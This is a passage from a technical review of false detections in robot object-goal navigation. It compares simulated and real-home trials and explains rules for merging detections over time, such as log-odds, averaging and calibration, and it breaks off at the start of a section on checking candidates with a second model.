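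Success rates from different papers are comparable if the papers used the same buildings, targets, label version, step limit and stopping distance, which is easy to overlook. The original scoring program requires the robot to stop within 10 cm of an accepted standing point, but Zhou and colleagues allowed 1 m. Their human tester scored 43% on HM3D v1 at 10 cm, 79% at 25 cm and 85% at 1 m. The best models reached about 80% at 1 m, which can be compared with the human tester's score under the same rule, but not with an older system's score at 10 cm.

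Changing the rule can also reverse a ranking. The corrected rule in *StopWatch* is stricter in one respect, because the target must be clearly visible from close to where the robot stops. On six-category HM3D, Uni-NaVid beat Nav-R², another end-to-end system, by 62.5% to 58.1% under the official rule but lost by 49.0% to 56.7% under the corrected one.

The share of failures caused by false detections can't be compared across papers, even when the buildings match, so the rise from SemExp's 47.7% to Wang and colleagues' 57% does not mean that detectors have become worse. The share of all searches is a better comparison, but it is still weak evidence of a trend. False detections ended about 27% of EEAux's searches on MP3D and 19.7% of HiCo-Nav's, which suggests some improvement, but HiCo-Nav had only 200 steps per search instead of 500, and so fewer chances to encounter a look-alike. Both figures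 also include an unknown number of valid stops that were counted as failures because of the labels.

A sound comparison across years requires running old and new systems on the same corrected searches. *StopWatch* does this for success rates. Yokoyama and colleagues' 2023 system succeeded in 52.8% of the corrected searches for unfamiliar categories, compared with 69.6% for the *StopWatch* system. Nobody seems to have done the same for false stops.

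## What happens in real buildings

In simulation, false stops end roughly one search in ten for many systems. Some of those errors may come from the simulator, because a poor scan of a building can make an object harder to recognise than it would be through a real camera. Simulators also usually supply perfect depth readings, which no real sensor does. A physical robot could therefore make fewer recognition errors than a simulated one, but fail in ways that don't occur in simulation.

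### The six-home study

The most detailed evidence comes from Gervet and colleagues, who took a robot into six homes and gave three systems the same 60 searches, for 45 hours of experiments. The targets were the six categories used in HM3D. The systems were:

- a modular system, which was SemExp with its learned exploration policy;

- a classical system, which was identical except that it always headed for the nearest unexplored area, whatever the target;

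- an end-to-end policy that had learned from human demonstrations in simulation.

The modular and classical systems used the same detector, a Mask R-CNN trained on real photographs. If one system made more recognition errors than the other, the difference would come from the route it took and the images its camera captured along the way.

The robot discarded depth readings beyond 4 m, so labels on more distant objects never reached its map. A search failed only if the robot stopped more than 1 m from the target, used up 200 steps without stopping, or bumped into things more than 20 times.

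| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The 81% includes successes added after a manual review. The simulator automatically scored 733 of 1,093 searches (67%) as successful. The team then reviewed failed runs by hand and added 157 in which the robot had reached an object of the right kind that the labellers had missed. Those 157 runs used perfect labels and a limit of 2,000 steps, so adding them assumes that the robot would also have succeeded with its own detector in 500 steps.

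The rise from 81% to 90% could also be chance, because 54 successes in 60 searches are consistent with a true rate of about 80% to 96% in homes like these. The study does show that the modular system worked about as well in real homes as in simulation, which was far from certain beforehand.

The end-to-end row mixes results from two versions of the policy. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten of its searches in a real home, so the team used a different version in the six homes. That version had scored only 48% in simulation but did better on the robot. When each version is compared with itself, success fell from 77% in simulation to zero in a real home for the first, and from 48% to 23% for the second.

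The supplement lists the steps and collisions for every run, which show roughly how the end-to-end policy failed. It exceeded the collision limit in 18 of its 46 failures and ran out of steps in another eight. The other 20 ended before either limit, so under the study's rules the robot must have stopped in the wrong place. The supplement doesn't separate stops at the wrong object from stops too far from the right one, but Gervet and colleagues describe runs in which the target was in view and the policy failed to stop near it.

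### Different failures in simulation and in homes

The modular system's failures had almost entirely different causes in the two settings.

| Cause of failure | Simulation (share of all searches) | Real homes (number of 60 searches) |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation error | 10.1% | 0 |
| Faulty walkable surface in the scanned building | 5.5% | does not apply |
| Exploration failure | 3.0% | 1 |
| Depth sensor error | does not apply | 5 |
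| Total | 18.6% | 6 |

Segmentation errors, in which the detector mislabeled or missed the object, accounted for more than half of the failures in simulation and none of those in real homes.

The two columns measure slightly different things. The 10.1% is a perception gap, calculated from the simulated robot's 733 successful searches with its own detector and 843 with perfect labels. The team attributed the whole difference of 110 to segmentation. Perfect labels do not exist for the real homes, so the team assigned a cause to each failed run instead. If a wrong label caused a detour and the robot then got stuck, the run could count as a segmentation failure in the first column but not in the second.

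The team also scanned one of the six homes and built a simulated copy, so that the robot could attempt the same ten searches in both. The modular system failed twice in the copy, both times because of segmentation errors, and once in the real home, apparently because of a reflection in a television. The layout, targets and starting points were the same, which suggests that the rendered images caused the two segmentation errors. Ten searches are too few to estimate a rate, but Gervet and colleagues' summary of the study includes a clear example of the mechanism, in which a detector trained on real photographs reports a bed in the simulated kitchen.

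### The image gap

Gervet and colleagues also measured how much worse a detector performs when it moves between real and rendered images. They used mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. They counted a predicted outline as correct if it had the right label and its overlap with the true outline was at least half of the total area the two outlines covered. Both missed objects and false detections lower mAP, so it can't show which kind of error increased.

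| Detector's training images | mAP on real images | mAP on simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Simulated | 0.10 | 0.45 |

A detector trained on real images lost 30% of its score in simulation, while one trained on simulated images lost 78% of its score in the real world, which would make it almost useless on a robot. Many teams had been retraining their detectors on simulated images because this improved their benchmark results.

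The team's tests of four end-to-end policies show the same effect on navigation. All four learned from human demonstrations, and three of them were then trained further by trial and error. Each policy attempted ten searches in one real home.

| Policy | Camera settings in training | Detector's training images | Further trial-and-error training | Success in simulation | Successes in the real home |
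|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark's | Simulated | Yes | 77% | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | Robot's | Simulated | Yes | 71% | 0 of 10 |
| 3 | Robot's | Real | Yes | 61% | 1 of 10 |
| 4 | Robot's | Real | No | 48% | 3 of 10 |

The policies' ranking in simulation is almost exactly reversed in the real home. Some policies differ by only one or two successful searches, so the exact ranking on the robot means little. The two policies whose detectors learned from simulated images failed all 20 of their combined real searches, while the other two succeeded in four of their combined 20.

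A better detector was not enough to fix the end-to-end policies, because they also take the camera image as direct input. Every frame looks different from those in training, and small mistakes accumulate over a long search. The modular system's exploration policy takes only the semantic map as input, and a patch of "couch" cells looks much the same whether the couch was real or rendered. The difference between real and rendered images therefore affects only the detector, which an engineer can replace without retraining anything else. Replacing the detector in an end-to-end policy requires retraining the policy.

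The gap can matter less if the targets are simple. In *Multi-Object Navigation in real environments using hybrid policies*, Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2024) had a robot find three cylinders in a fixed order in a real building with windows and glass panels. They trained their segmentation model only on simulated images, yet the system outperformed the end-to-end competitor on the robot. The real cylinders were replicas of the simulated ones, which probably made them much easier to recognise than an unfamiliar sofa.

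Detectors trained on real photographs make extra mistakes on renderings, so simulated tests probably overstate how often they would mislead a robot in a real home. The size of this effect today is unknown because the mAP figures come from 2022 and from images of a single home. Current detectors, trained on far more varied images, may make fewer mistakes on renderings.

### Mirrors, televisions and blocked doorways

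Five of the modular system's six real-world failures came from the depth sensor, two involving reflections in televisions and three involving noisy readings. The classical system had one similar failure, caused by a mirror.

A mirror can make a robot map an object that does not exist. Suppose a bed stands 2 m in front of a mirrored wardrobe. The reflected light reaches the camera as if from a second bed 2 m behind the mirror. The robot's depth camera calculates distance by comparing views from two lenses, so it can measure the distance to this second bed just as it would for a real one. The detector labels the reflection "bed", and the system adds a bed to the map behind the wardrobe. The system also leaves the mirror off the map, so the planner treats the glass as open floor. Gervet and colleagues show a map with this kind of duplicate bed.

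They classify a reflected bed as a depth error, since the detector has correctly recognised the image of a bed, but it affects the navigation policy in the same way as any other false detection. Extra views may not help, since the reflection can look like a bed from every angle at which it is visible. In the classical system's mirror failure, the robot collided 37 times in 126 steps while looking for a toilet.

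Televisions caused the opposite problem. A reflection on the dark screen gave readings beyond the sensor's range, so the system never put the television on the map. If the television is the target, the robot has nowhere to go even when the detector recognises it in the image, which amounts to a missed detection. If the robot is looking for something else, the television is an obstacle that the map doesn't show. In one search for a chair, a television reflection led to 25 collisions in 145 steps.

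Noisy depth readings also sometimes filled a doorway with obstacles on the map when the robot approached it at an angle, cutting off the room behind it. This may not explain all three of the modular system's noise failures. Two of them ended after 101 and 137 steps with few collisions, so by the study's rules the robot had stopped in the wrong place. Noisy depth may have put a correctly labelled plant or toilet in the wrong position on the map, although the supplement does not describe these runs in detail.

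None of these problems appears in a simulator with perfect depth. Adding artificial noise is not an easy fix. When Gervet and colleagues trained an end-to-end policy with Habitat's noise model, the policy did worse on the real robot, presumably because the artificial noise did not resemble their camera's noise.

### How much a count of zero shows

The modular system had no segmentation failures in 60 real searches, but its true failure rate could still be almost one search in 20. If each search has a chance $p$ of failing this way, the chance of no such failures in 60 is $(1-p)^{60}$, by the same formula as for clean frames, and this falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.049. The true rate is unlikely to be as high as the simulator's 10.1%, since the chance of no failures in 60 searches would then be about one in 600. The difference between simulation and reality is probably genuine, although the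 real robot had 200 steps instead of 500 and so had less time to come across a look-alike.

The classical system's results are another reason not to take the zero literally. It used the same detector in the same homes, and three of its 12 failures were segmentation errors. One happened during a search for a television, and two during searches for beds in the same home. Two of the three runs ended well before the step limit with only six or seven collisions, which under the study's rules means the robot stopped in the wrong place.

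The modular system found all three of those targets from the same starting points. The detector and the furniture had not changed, so the results most likely differed because the two systems took different routes and saw different objects, or saw the same objects from different angles. In another run, the modular system might have met the same look-alikes. Counting both systems gives three segmentation failures in 120 searches, or 2.5%, which is a more sensible estimate than zero. The two systems shared homes and targets, so the searches are not fully independent, and the estimate is less certain than it would be with 120 independent searches.

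The choice of targets also limits how far the result generalizes. All six categories are common in the detector's training photographs, and most are large, so the study provides little evidence about how a robot would perform when looking for a bottle, a book or a particular piece of office equipment.

### Trials with other robots and targets

Chaplot and colleagues had earlier tested SemExp in a real building on a different robot, where it succeeded in 13 of 20 searches (65%). They concluded that perfect depth was not critical, since the system still worked with a real sensor. Gervet and colleagues' later results suggest that depth errors can still account for most of the remaining failures. The earlier paper gives no causes for its seven failures, so we can't tell how many the detector caused.

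*SEMNAV* (Flor-Rodríguez-Rabadán, Gutiérrez-Álvarez and colleagues, 2025) gives an end-to-end policy a segmented image, in which each pixel's colour stands for an object category, to help it transfer from simulation to real buildings. The best version also received the ordinary camera image. In the first of three houses, a policy that used only the camera image failed all five searches, while each version with segmentation succeeded in three of five. Across all three houses, the best version succeeded in 11 of 15 searches (73%), compared with 78% in simulation. Fifteen searches are very few, but the result fits Gervet and colleagues' view that policies transfer better when they work from object labels.

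The approach also makes the policy depend on those labels. The robots failed to reach the bed in two of the houses, and the paper attributes both failures to collisions with a sofa, because the segmentation model often confused sofas with beds. But it also reports that the first house had no bed the robots could reach, and that they tried to climb the stairs there. The confusion therefore clearly explains only one of the failures, though it may have contributed to the other.

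In a simulated experiment in the same paper, Flor-Rodríguez-Rabadán and colleagues gave each object category a 30% chance of receiving a random wrong label, and success fell only from 76.2% to 69.9%. The wrong labels changed during the search, so the policy had a good chance of receiving the right one later. A model tends to misidentify a look-alike repeatedly, which may explain why this kind of mistake is harmful. Random errors are therefore a poor guide to the damage look-alikes do.

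Zhou and colleagues used a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to control a four-legged robot with an ordinary colour camera. They gave it 31 instructions in a laboratory and on an office floor, and judged 21 of the runs successful. In one failure, the model turned the robot around, lost track of the robot arm it was supposed to find, and stopped at a monitor cart, which it reported as the arm. In two others, the robot went to the wrong one of several similar chairs. Only the first failure is a false detection in the sense used here, because the objects in the other two were chairs.

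Most of the remaining failures had little to do with recognition. The robot's rear caught in a doorway because the model turned too soon, and in another run a commanded 90-degree turn produced only about 11 degrees. The model also lost count of pillars as the robot walked past them. In one test involving a reflection, the robot walked to a glass door and the model correctly reported what kind of robot it was controlling. The instruction had told it to look for its reflection, so this doesn't show that it would recognise a reflected bed as a reflection without a hint. Zhou and colleagues designed the tasks by hand to probe particular abilities, and warn against treating the results as a success rate.

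Over longer distances, the evidence on false detections is mostly anecdotal. *WildOS* (Shah, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that searches outdoors for any object an operator names, given a rough location or direction to start from. In one run, it travelled about 150 m through a research campus to a large NASA sign. In others, it searched for an orange flag, a garbage container and a golf cart. The system combines detections from many viewpoints, so a brief detection error has little effect.

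According to Shah and colleagues, the main remaining risk is that the vision model mislabels an object from many viewpoints. They say this has become noticeably less frequent with modern models, but they give no counts. They also found that a single detection threshold did not suit every kind of object, and suggest that separate thresholds would reduce false positives. Setting separate thresholds is a practical problem for any open-vocabulary system, because nobody can tune one in advance for every object a user might name.

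*Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* reports the least favourable count. The table compares its trial with the other trials that assigned causes to individual failures.

| Trial | Targets | Runs | Failures blamed on wrong or missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervet and colleagues, modular | Six common categories | 60 | 0 |
| Gervet and colleagues, classical | The same six | 60 | 3 |
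| Flor-Rodríguez-Rabadán and colleagues | Five common categories | 15 | 1 or 2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Objects named in hand-written instructions | 31 | 1 |
| Room-mediated navigation trial | Eleven targets, including a fridge and a projector | 66 | 15 |

The last row amounts to 23% of searches, compared with 2.5% for the two systems in the six homes. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of targets probably matters a great deal, but we can't be certain it explains the difference because the trials also used different robots, buildings and detectors. Even without the projector, false positives ended ten of 60 searches (17%), which is higher than most of the rates measured in simulation.

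Real camera images therefore seem to help protect a robot from false detections of beds, couches and other objects that appear in thousands of the detector's training photographs, but they do not protect it in general. False detections may still mislead a robot in most of its searches for a projector.

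## Combining detections over time

A sofa may appear in dozens of frames as a robot drives up to it, and the detector may label it a bed in only one of them. Combining the detections from all those frames could correct the mistake, but SemExp's map keeps it because the map never lowers a "bed" value once it has recorded one. Researchers have proposed many other ways to merge repeated detections, and the choice of method can more than double a robot's success rate.

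### Seven merging rules

In each frame, the detector gives a map cell a score between 0 and 1 for the target category. The system then combines that score with whatever the cell already holds, by one of these rules:

- Latest label: the newest frame overwrites the cell.

- Maximum: the cell keeps the highest score it has ever received.

- Hits per view: the map counts how many frames showed the cell from nearby, and in how many of those the detector reported the target. The robot accepts the target if it has enough views and a high enough ratio. Otherwise, it stops marking the target there.

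- Counts with decay: each detection adds 1 to the cell, and each update without one multiplies the total by a factor below 1. The cell counts as the target while its total is above a threshold. This rule comes from a system called SkillFusion.

- Bayesian log-odds: the map treats each frame as independent evidence and adds the evidence up on a logarithmic scale.

- Plain averaging: the cell holds the mean of all its scores.

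- Weighted averaging: each frame's weight is 1 divided by the detector's uncertainty in that frame, so confident frames count for more.

The table shows the results of applying the rules to two sequences of scores for "bed". A score above 0.5 counts as a hit. The log-odds and weighted rules assume that the object is either a bed or a sofa, and that both are equally likely at the start.

| Rule | After scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7 | After ten scores of 0.6 |
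|---|---|---|
| Latest label | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Hits per view | 1 of 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Counts with decay | 1 | 10 |
| Log-odds | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| Plain averaging | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| Weighted averaging | 0.35 | 0.6 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the robot accepts a bed from the three-frame sequence under the latest-label and maximum rules, but not under either kind of averaging.

In the ten-frame sequence, the detector only mildly favours a bed, but the hits-per-view score still reaches 100% because that score ignores each hit's confidence. Combining the frames by log-odds gives 0.98, for a different reason.

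### How log-odds fusion becomes overconfident

A score of $p$ corresponds to odds of $p$ to $1-p$. If the frames are independent, Bayes' rule says to multiply their odds, which is the same as adding the logarithms:

$$\log\frac{P_n}{1-P_n} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the score in frame $i$ and $P_n$ is the combined probability after $n$ frames. A score of 0.6 gives odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the odds from ten such frames gives about 58 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

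That would be right if the ten observations were independent. But ten consecutive frames of one sofa are nearly the same picture, so together they provide little more information than one frame, and the probability should stay close to 0.6, as it does with averaging. When the views are different, averaging gives too low a probability, because ten independent scores of 0.6 should together be convincing, but an average can't exceed its highest score.

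Correia Marques, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping*, give a more extreme example. If a detector gives one category a score of 0.51 in each of 50 nearby views, log-odds fusion raises the confidence to 0.88. One overconfident frame can also dominate the result. One score of 0.99 and four scores of 0.3 combine to a probability of 0.77, although the average of the five is 0.44. In tests on scans of indoor scenes, log-odds fusion was the most widely used method but among the worst at matching confidence to accuracy.

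Some recent systems therefore avoid multiplying the detector's probabilities. In *PSG-Nav*, each frame counts as one vote for its top category, and an object's probability of being a bed is the share of votes for "bed". The paper's reason is that open-vocabulary detectors are poorly calibrated. *Integrating Deep RL and Bayesian Inference for ObjectNav in Mobile Robotics* (2026) keeps a Bayesian belief for each cell but merges frames with a deliberately cautious rule, because the standard rule produces overconfident beliefs when detections are noisy. Voting doesn't solve the problem of repeated views, because twenty near-identical frames from a misleading angle still count as twenty votes.

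### Calibration and uncertainty

A detector is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that labels with 60% confidence are correct about 60% of the time. Most neural networks are overconfident. The usual repair is temperature scaling, which changes how the network turns its raw scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c/t}}{\sum_{k} e^{l_k/t}}$$

Here $l_c$ is the raw score for category $c$, and $t$ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose a network with only two categories gives a sofa a raw score of 4 for "bed" and 2 for "sofa". With $t=1$, the probability of a bed is 0.88. With $t=2$, it falls to 0.73. "Bed" still has the higher probability, so temperature scaling doesn't correct the label in a single image, but it makes the probabilities more useful for merging frames and deciding when to stop.

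Engineers choose the temperature that works best on a set of labelled images. Prasanna and colleagues did this for two networks that label every pixel, using images from HM3D buildings. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 26 percentage points to 5 for EMSANet, which uses both colour and depth, but by only one point for Segformer.

Good calibration on single images doesn't guarantee a calibrated map. When Correia Marques and colleagues calibrated Segformer on images and merged the results by log-odds, the calibration error fell from 0.124 to 0.114 on the images but only from 0.451 to 0.450 on the map. Choosing the temperature to suit the finished map reduced the map's error to 0.176 but raised the error on the images to 0.546. Presumably, that temperature made the confidence in each frame's predictions far too low, which offset the repeated counting.

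Prasanna and colleagues also needed a measure of uncertainty that takes all the categories into account. They used normalised entropy:

$$u = -\frac{\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c}{\log C}$$

$C$ is the number of categories. The value is 0 when one category has all the probability and 1 when every category has an equal share. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, which would make every uncertainty zero or negative.)

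In their method, the robot uses this measure to set each frame's weight in the average, then computes it again from the averaged probabilities in the map cell. The robot declares the target found only if it is within 1 m of the target on its map and the cell's uncertainty is below 0.4.

This check works well with averaging because the average reflects disagreement between frames. Suppose there are three categories, and five frames show the same object. Three frames give "bed" a probability of 0.9 and two give "sofa" 0.9, with 0.05 for each of the other two categories in every frame. The average is 0.56 for "bed" and 0.39 for "sofa", with an uncertainty of 0.77, so the robot doesn't stop. Log-odds fusion gives "bed" 0.95 with an uncertainty of 0.19, so the robot stops, even though two of the five frames strongly favored "sofa".

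### How merging changes false stops

Prasanna and colleagues compared the rules on HM3D with five target categories, tuning each rule's settings in training buildings. They first ran the shortest-path test, applying every rule to the same images and using it only to decide when to declare the target found. The table shows the results with EMSANet as the detector. The last column shows the number of false detections on the map per search.

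| Rule | Success | False stops | Never stopped | False detections on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth perception | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.11 |
| Latest label | 30.1% | 67.0% | 3.0% | 5.81 |
| Averaging, calibrated, no uncertainty check | 44.7% | 52.0% | 3.3% | 4.34 |
| Averaging, uncalibrated, with the check | 47.9% | 48.2% | 3.9% | 4.48 |
| Counts with decay | 67.8% | 20.3% | 11.9% | 0.73 |
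| Hits per view | 69.2% | 12.4% | 18.4% | 0.52 |
| Log-odds, calibrated, with the check | 70.3% | 19.1% | 10.6% | 4.52 |
| Latest label, ignoring uncertain detections | 71.7% | 7.9% | 20.4% | 0.28 |
| Averaging, calibrated, with the check | 73.8% | 8.5% | 17.7% | 4.57 |
| Weighted averaging, calibrated, with the check | 74.9% | 8.7% | 16.4% | 4.58 |

Weighted averaging raised success from 30.1% to 74.9% and cut false stops from 67.0% to 8.7%, but it only reduced false detections on the map to 4.58 per search, from 5.81 under the latest-label rule. The robot did not stop at most of the remaining false detections because the averaged cells were too uncertain.

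The same caution made the robot reject real targets. The share of searches in which it never stopped rose from 3.0% to 16.4%. Gaps in the map explain at most about half of these cases, because a real target was missing from the map 0.08 times per search. In the rest, the robot reached a target that was on its map but was not certain enough to stop.

The check and the calibration matter more than the averaging. Averaging reached 73.8% with both, but only 44.7% without the check and 47.9% without calibration. An overconfident detector probably makes the check useless, because it also gives wrong labels high confidence. Ignoring uncertain detections without merging frames reached 71.7%, only three points below the best result.

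Weighting the frames by uncertainty improved on plain averaging by only about one point. Combining them by log-odds, with the same calibrated probabilities and a similar check, caused more than twice as many false stops as averaging, as expected from its overconfidence.

In a second experiment, a learned policy chose the route.

| Rule | Success | False stops | Never stopped | False detections on the map | SPL |
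|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth perception | 75.0% | 3.8% | 21.2% | 0.18 | 27.9% |
| Latest label | 15.8% | 81.8% | 2.4% | 3.51 | 7.1% |
| Latest label, ignoring uncertain detections | 51.2% | 20.0% | 28.8% | 0.44 | 13.9% |
| Log-odds | 52.9% | 27.1% | 20.0% | 5.26 | 19.2% |
| Weighted averaging | 56.4% | 15.6% | 28.0% | 6.16 | 19.2% |

The perception gap shrank from 59 points with the latest label to 19 with weighted averaging. The number of false detections on the map rose from 3.51 to 6.16, probably because a robot that doesn't stop early sees more of the building. The share of searches in which the robot never stopped rose from 2.4% to 28.0%. It was so low under the latest-label rule because most searches ended at a false target before the robot could run out of time. Even with perfect labels, the robot never stopped in 21.2% of searches, so imperfect perception accounted for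 only about seven points of the 28.0%.

Merging frames had a clearer advantage here over ignoring uncertain detections, raising success by five points and SPL from 13.9% to 19.2%. Ignoring uncertain detections removes false targets from the map, but also real ones that the robot could have approached and confirmed.

The best detector also depends on the merging rule. On the fixed path with the latest label, EMSANet scored 30.1%, below Segformer at 41.9% and Mask R-CNN at 46.1%. With the best rule for each detector, EMSANet scored highest at 74.9%, followed by Segformer at 70.4% and Mask R-CNN at 59.2%. Mask R-CNN doesn't give a full set of probabilities for every pixel, so Prasanna and colleagues could not use averaging or log-odds with it.

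Weighted averaging did not always perform best. With Segformer and the learned policy, it succeeded in 52.9% of searches, compared with 54.3% for counts with decay. Prasanna and colleagues point out that Segformer remained poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling, and that SkillFusion's rule had been developed with Segformer.

These gains may be smaller on a real robot. The simulator supplied the robot's exact position, so labels from different frames went into the right cells. The team also calibrated the detectors on labelled images from the same collection of buildings, and the owner of a new household robot would not have such images.

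### Learning how to weigh the evidence

Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to judge a candidate from its history. Their robot drives towards anything that scores above 0.5 for the target. Once it is within 1 m, it looks up four numbers that its map has stored for that spot:

- the number of frames in which the spot was in view;

- the sum of its scores for the target category;

- its highest score for the target category;

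- its highest score for any other category.

In the example of a sofa that looks like a bed in the fourth frame, the last number would be high because the detector had labelled the object a sofa three times. A naive Bayes classifier, one for each target category, then accepts or rejects the candidate. The classifier treats each number as separate evidence, although the sum and the maximum of the same scores are related.

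The verifier raised success only slightly on the test set of the 2021 Habitat competition, from 22.2% with single-frame detection to 23.7%. In a separate test on 15 categories, average success rose from 35% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Success rose from 44% to 51% for beds and from 35% to 43% for toilets, stayed at 31% for sofas, and fell from 56% to 46% for cushions. The classifier's training data came from the validation episodes, so the competition result is the more reliable test.

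The verifier performed poorly when Prasanna and colleagues rebuilt it. On the fixed path with EMSANet, it succeeded in 32.7% of searches, compared with 30.1% for the latest label, and false stops ended 63.8%. With the learned policy, it succeeded in 18.1%, compared with 15.8%. This may not be a fair test of the original, because Luo and colleagues had not released their trained classifier. Prasanna and colleagues trained a new one on only 64 searches along shortest paths, and its input came from an uncalibrated detector. Still, the gains of 2.6 and 2.3 points are larger than the 1.5 points that Luo and colleagues measured in the competition.

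### Tracking whole objects and their look-alikes

A few stray map cells can mislead a robot that judges each cell separately. Many newer systems therefore merge evidence for whole objects.

In *IntentNav* (2026), the robot accepts a target if the detector reported it in at least two of the last three frames. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a false detection, the chance of two or more in three frames would be 2.8%. Consecutive frames are far from independent, so the real protection is weaker. As the robot approaches, it also counts the frames in which the target should be visible but the detector doesn't report it. It skips frames in which something blocks the view, so that it doesn't give up on a real target behind a table.

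Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ApexNav*, keep a fuller record. Before the search, a language model lists objects that the detector might confuse with the target, and sets a confidence threshold for the target. The detector then looks for the target and the look-alikes together. For each label on an object, the system stores a confidence $c$ and a volume $n$, which is the number of 3D points that have supported the label so far. A new detection with confidence $c'$ and $v$ points updates both:

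$$n_{\text{new}} = n + v, \qquad c_{\text{new}} = \frac{n\,c + v\,c'}{n + v}$$

This weighted average favors frames that show more of the object. The object gets the label with the highest total $c \times n$ (confidence times number of points) across frames. For example, suppose two frames each label an object "couch" with a confidence of 0.8 over 400 points, and a third labels it "bed" with 0.9 over 400 points. The totals are 640 for "couch" and 360 for "bed", so the object remains a couch, whereas the maximum rule would label it "bed".

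The system also lowers its confidence in a known object when the object is in view but the detector doesn't report it. It does this by applying the same formula with $c' = 0$. Suppose the detector labels a table "bed" with a confidence of 0.8 over 300 points, and then reports nothing in two frames that show the same 300 points. The confidence falls to 0.8 × 300 / 900, or 0.27. Zhang and colleagues show such a case, in which the robot sets off towards a table and abandons it two steps later.

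They then removed or replaced one part of the method at a time and measured the success rate.

| Version | HM3D v1 | HM3D v2 | MP3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest score only | 44.5% | 55.0% | 27.8% |
| Maximum score | 51.4% | 67.9% | 32.1% |
| No penalty when the detector reports nothing | 50.5% | 70.2% | 35.6% |
| No list of look-alikes | 57.0% | 75.0% | 28.7% |
| Full method | 59.6% | 76.2% | 39.2% |

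The list of look-alikes added only 1.2 points on HM3D v2, but 10.5 points on MP3D, which has many similar categories. Keeping the maximum score worked better than keeping the latest one on all three tests, perhaps because the system also keeps high scores for the look-alikes, which can outweigh a single false "bed" detection.

Even the full method stopped at a wrong object in more than 11% of searches on each test. Zhang and colleagues attribute these false stops mainly to persistent detection errors and merging mistakes, such as combining detections of different objects. Unlabelled targets also caused some failures.

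Liu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *AECNav*, object that averaging can never make a robot more confident than its best single frame, however many views agree. They return to log-odds, with one value for each object, and add several safeguards:

- A new object starts at 0, which means a 50% chance of being the target.

- The detector scores the target and up to three look-alikes in each frame. The object's value rises if the target leads by at least 0.1 and falls if a look-alike does. Otherwise it stays the same.

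- Each frame in which the whole object should be visible but the detector reports nothing subtracts about 0.4.

- The value can't go above 4 (98%) or below −4 (2%). The robot can therefore still change its mind after a long run of wrong labels.

- The robot stops only if the value is above 1 (73%) in at least two of five consecutive frames and the object is within 0.5 m.

With these numbers, an object's value would fall from the maximum to below the stopping level after about eight frames without a detection. However, the safeguards don't deal with repeated views. Two near-identical frames of a sofa still count twice and can satisfy the two-of-five rule.

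On HM3D v2, success was 71.9% when the robot drove to the first detection, 81.9% when it added up evidence for the target, and 84.7% when it also used evidence from look-alikes and missing detections. *ApexNav* reached 76.2%, but the difference doesn't show that log-odds is better than averaging, because Liu and colleagues also used a newer vision model. When they replaced it with the older models used in *ApexNav*, success fell to 75.9%.

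They also ran 40 searches with a four-legged robot in real buildings, and 38 succeeded. In the five searches for a chair, they placed sofas and benches nearby, and the robot found the chair every time. Neither failure was a false stop. In one, the camera never faced the corner with the coffee machine, and in the other, the robot ran out of steps while looking for an elevator.

That coffee machine illustrates another limit. As *DRIVE-Nav* notes, merging detections can't recover a target that the detector never reported.

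### Errors that persist from every viewpoint

To decide where its outdoor robot should explore, *WildOS* multiplies three confidences for each frontier: how well its direction matches the way to the goal, how easily the robot can reach it over safe ground, and how much the place looks like an opening. Confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a product of 0.16, whereas their average would be 0.67. One mistakenly high confidence therefore can't make a bad frontier look good, although one mistakenly low confidence can rule out a good frontier. The score affects only the route and isn't used to check whether the robot has identified the target correctly.

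The system merges detections of the target separately, treating each one as a line of sight from the camera. It scatters 1,000 points per view along these lines, at random distances of 1 to 100 m, and gives more weight to points close to the lines from many views. It then estimates the target's position from the weighted points. A false detection in a single frame adds a line that few others cross, so it should shift the estimate only slightly.

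In a simulated test with a target 60 to 100 m away, the average position error fell from 35 m with two views to 8.5 m with fifteen. Shah and colleagues added errors to the outlines and camera positions, but every detection was of the real target, so the test did not measure how well the method rejects false detections.

If the detector labels a shed "house" from every side, all the lines cross at the shed, and the robot becomes more certain of where the "house" is. This is the main remaining risk that Shah and colleagues describe, and the indoor methods share it. If a sofa scores 0.95 for "bed" from every angle, averaging gives 0.95, log-odds fusion gives a score close to 1, and the uncertainty is low enough for the robot to stop. Calibration doesn't help either, because a detector that is right 19 times out of 20 when it reports 0.95 can still be wrong about this sofa every time the robot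 looks at it.

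## Checking a candidate with a second model

A second model might correct the persistent errors that merging can't, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes. In many recent systems, the detector therefore only proposes candidates, and a VLM examines each one before the robot commits to it. These systems still need the detector, mainly because the VLM is slow. The detector in *RTNav* (Lee, Zhang and Chen, 2026) runs about 15 times a second, whereas a VLM can take several seconds to answer one question.

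Unlu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of this check in *Reliable Semantic Understanding for Real World Zero-shot Object Goal Navigation*. They used one VLM, InstructBLIP, to check the detections of another, GLIP. If the two models' outputs disagreed, the system went back to GLIP. In RoboTHOR, a set of simulated apartments, the robot succeeded in 35.2% of about 1,800 searches, compared with 34.5% for an earlier system that also used GLIP. The difference is about 13 searches and could easily be due to chance.

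### What the checker receives

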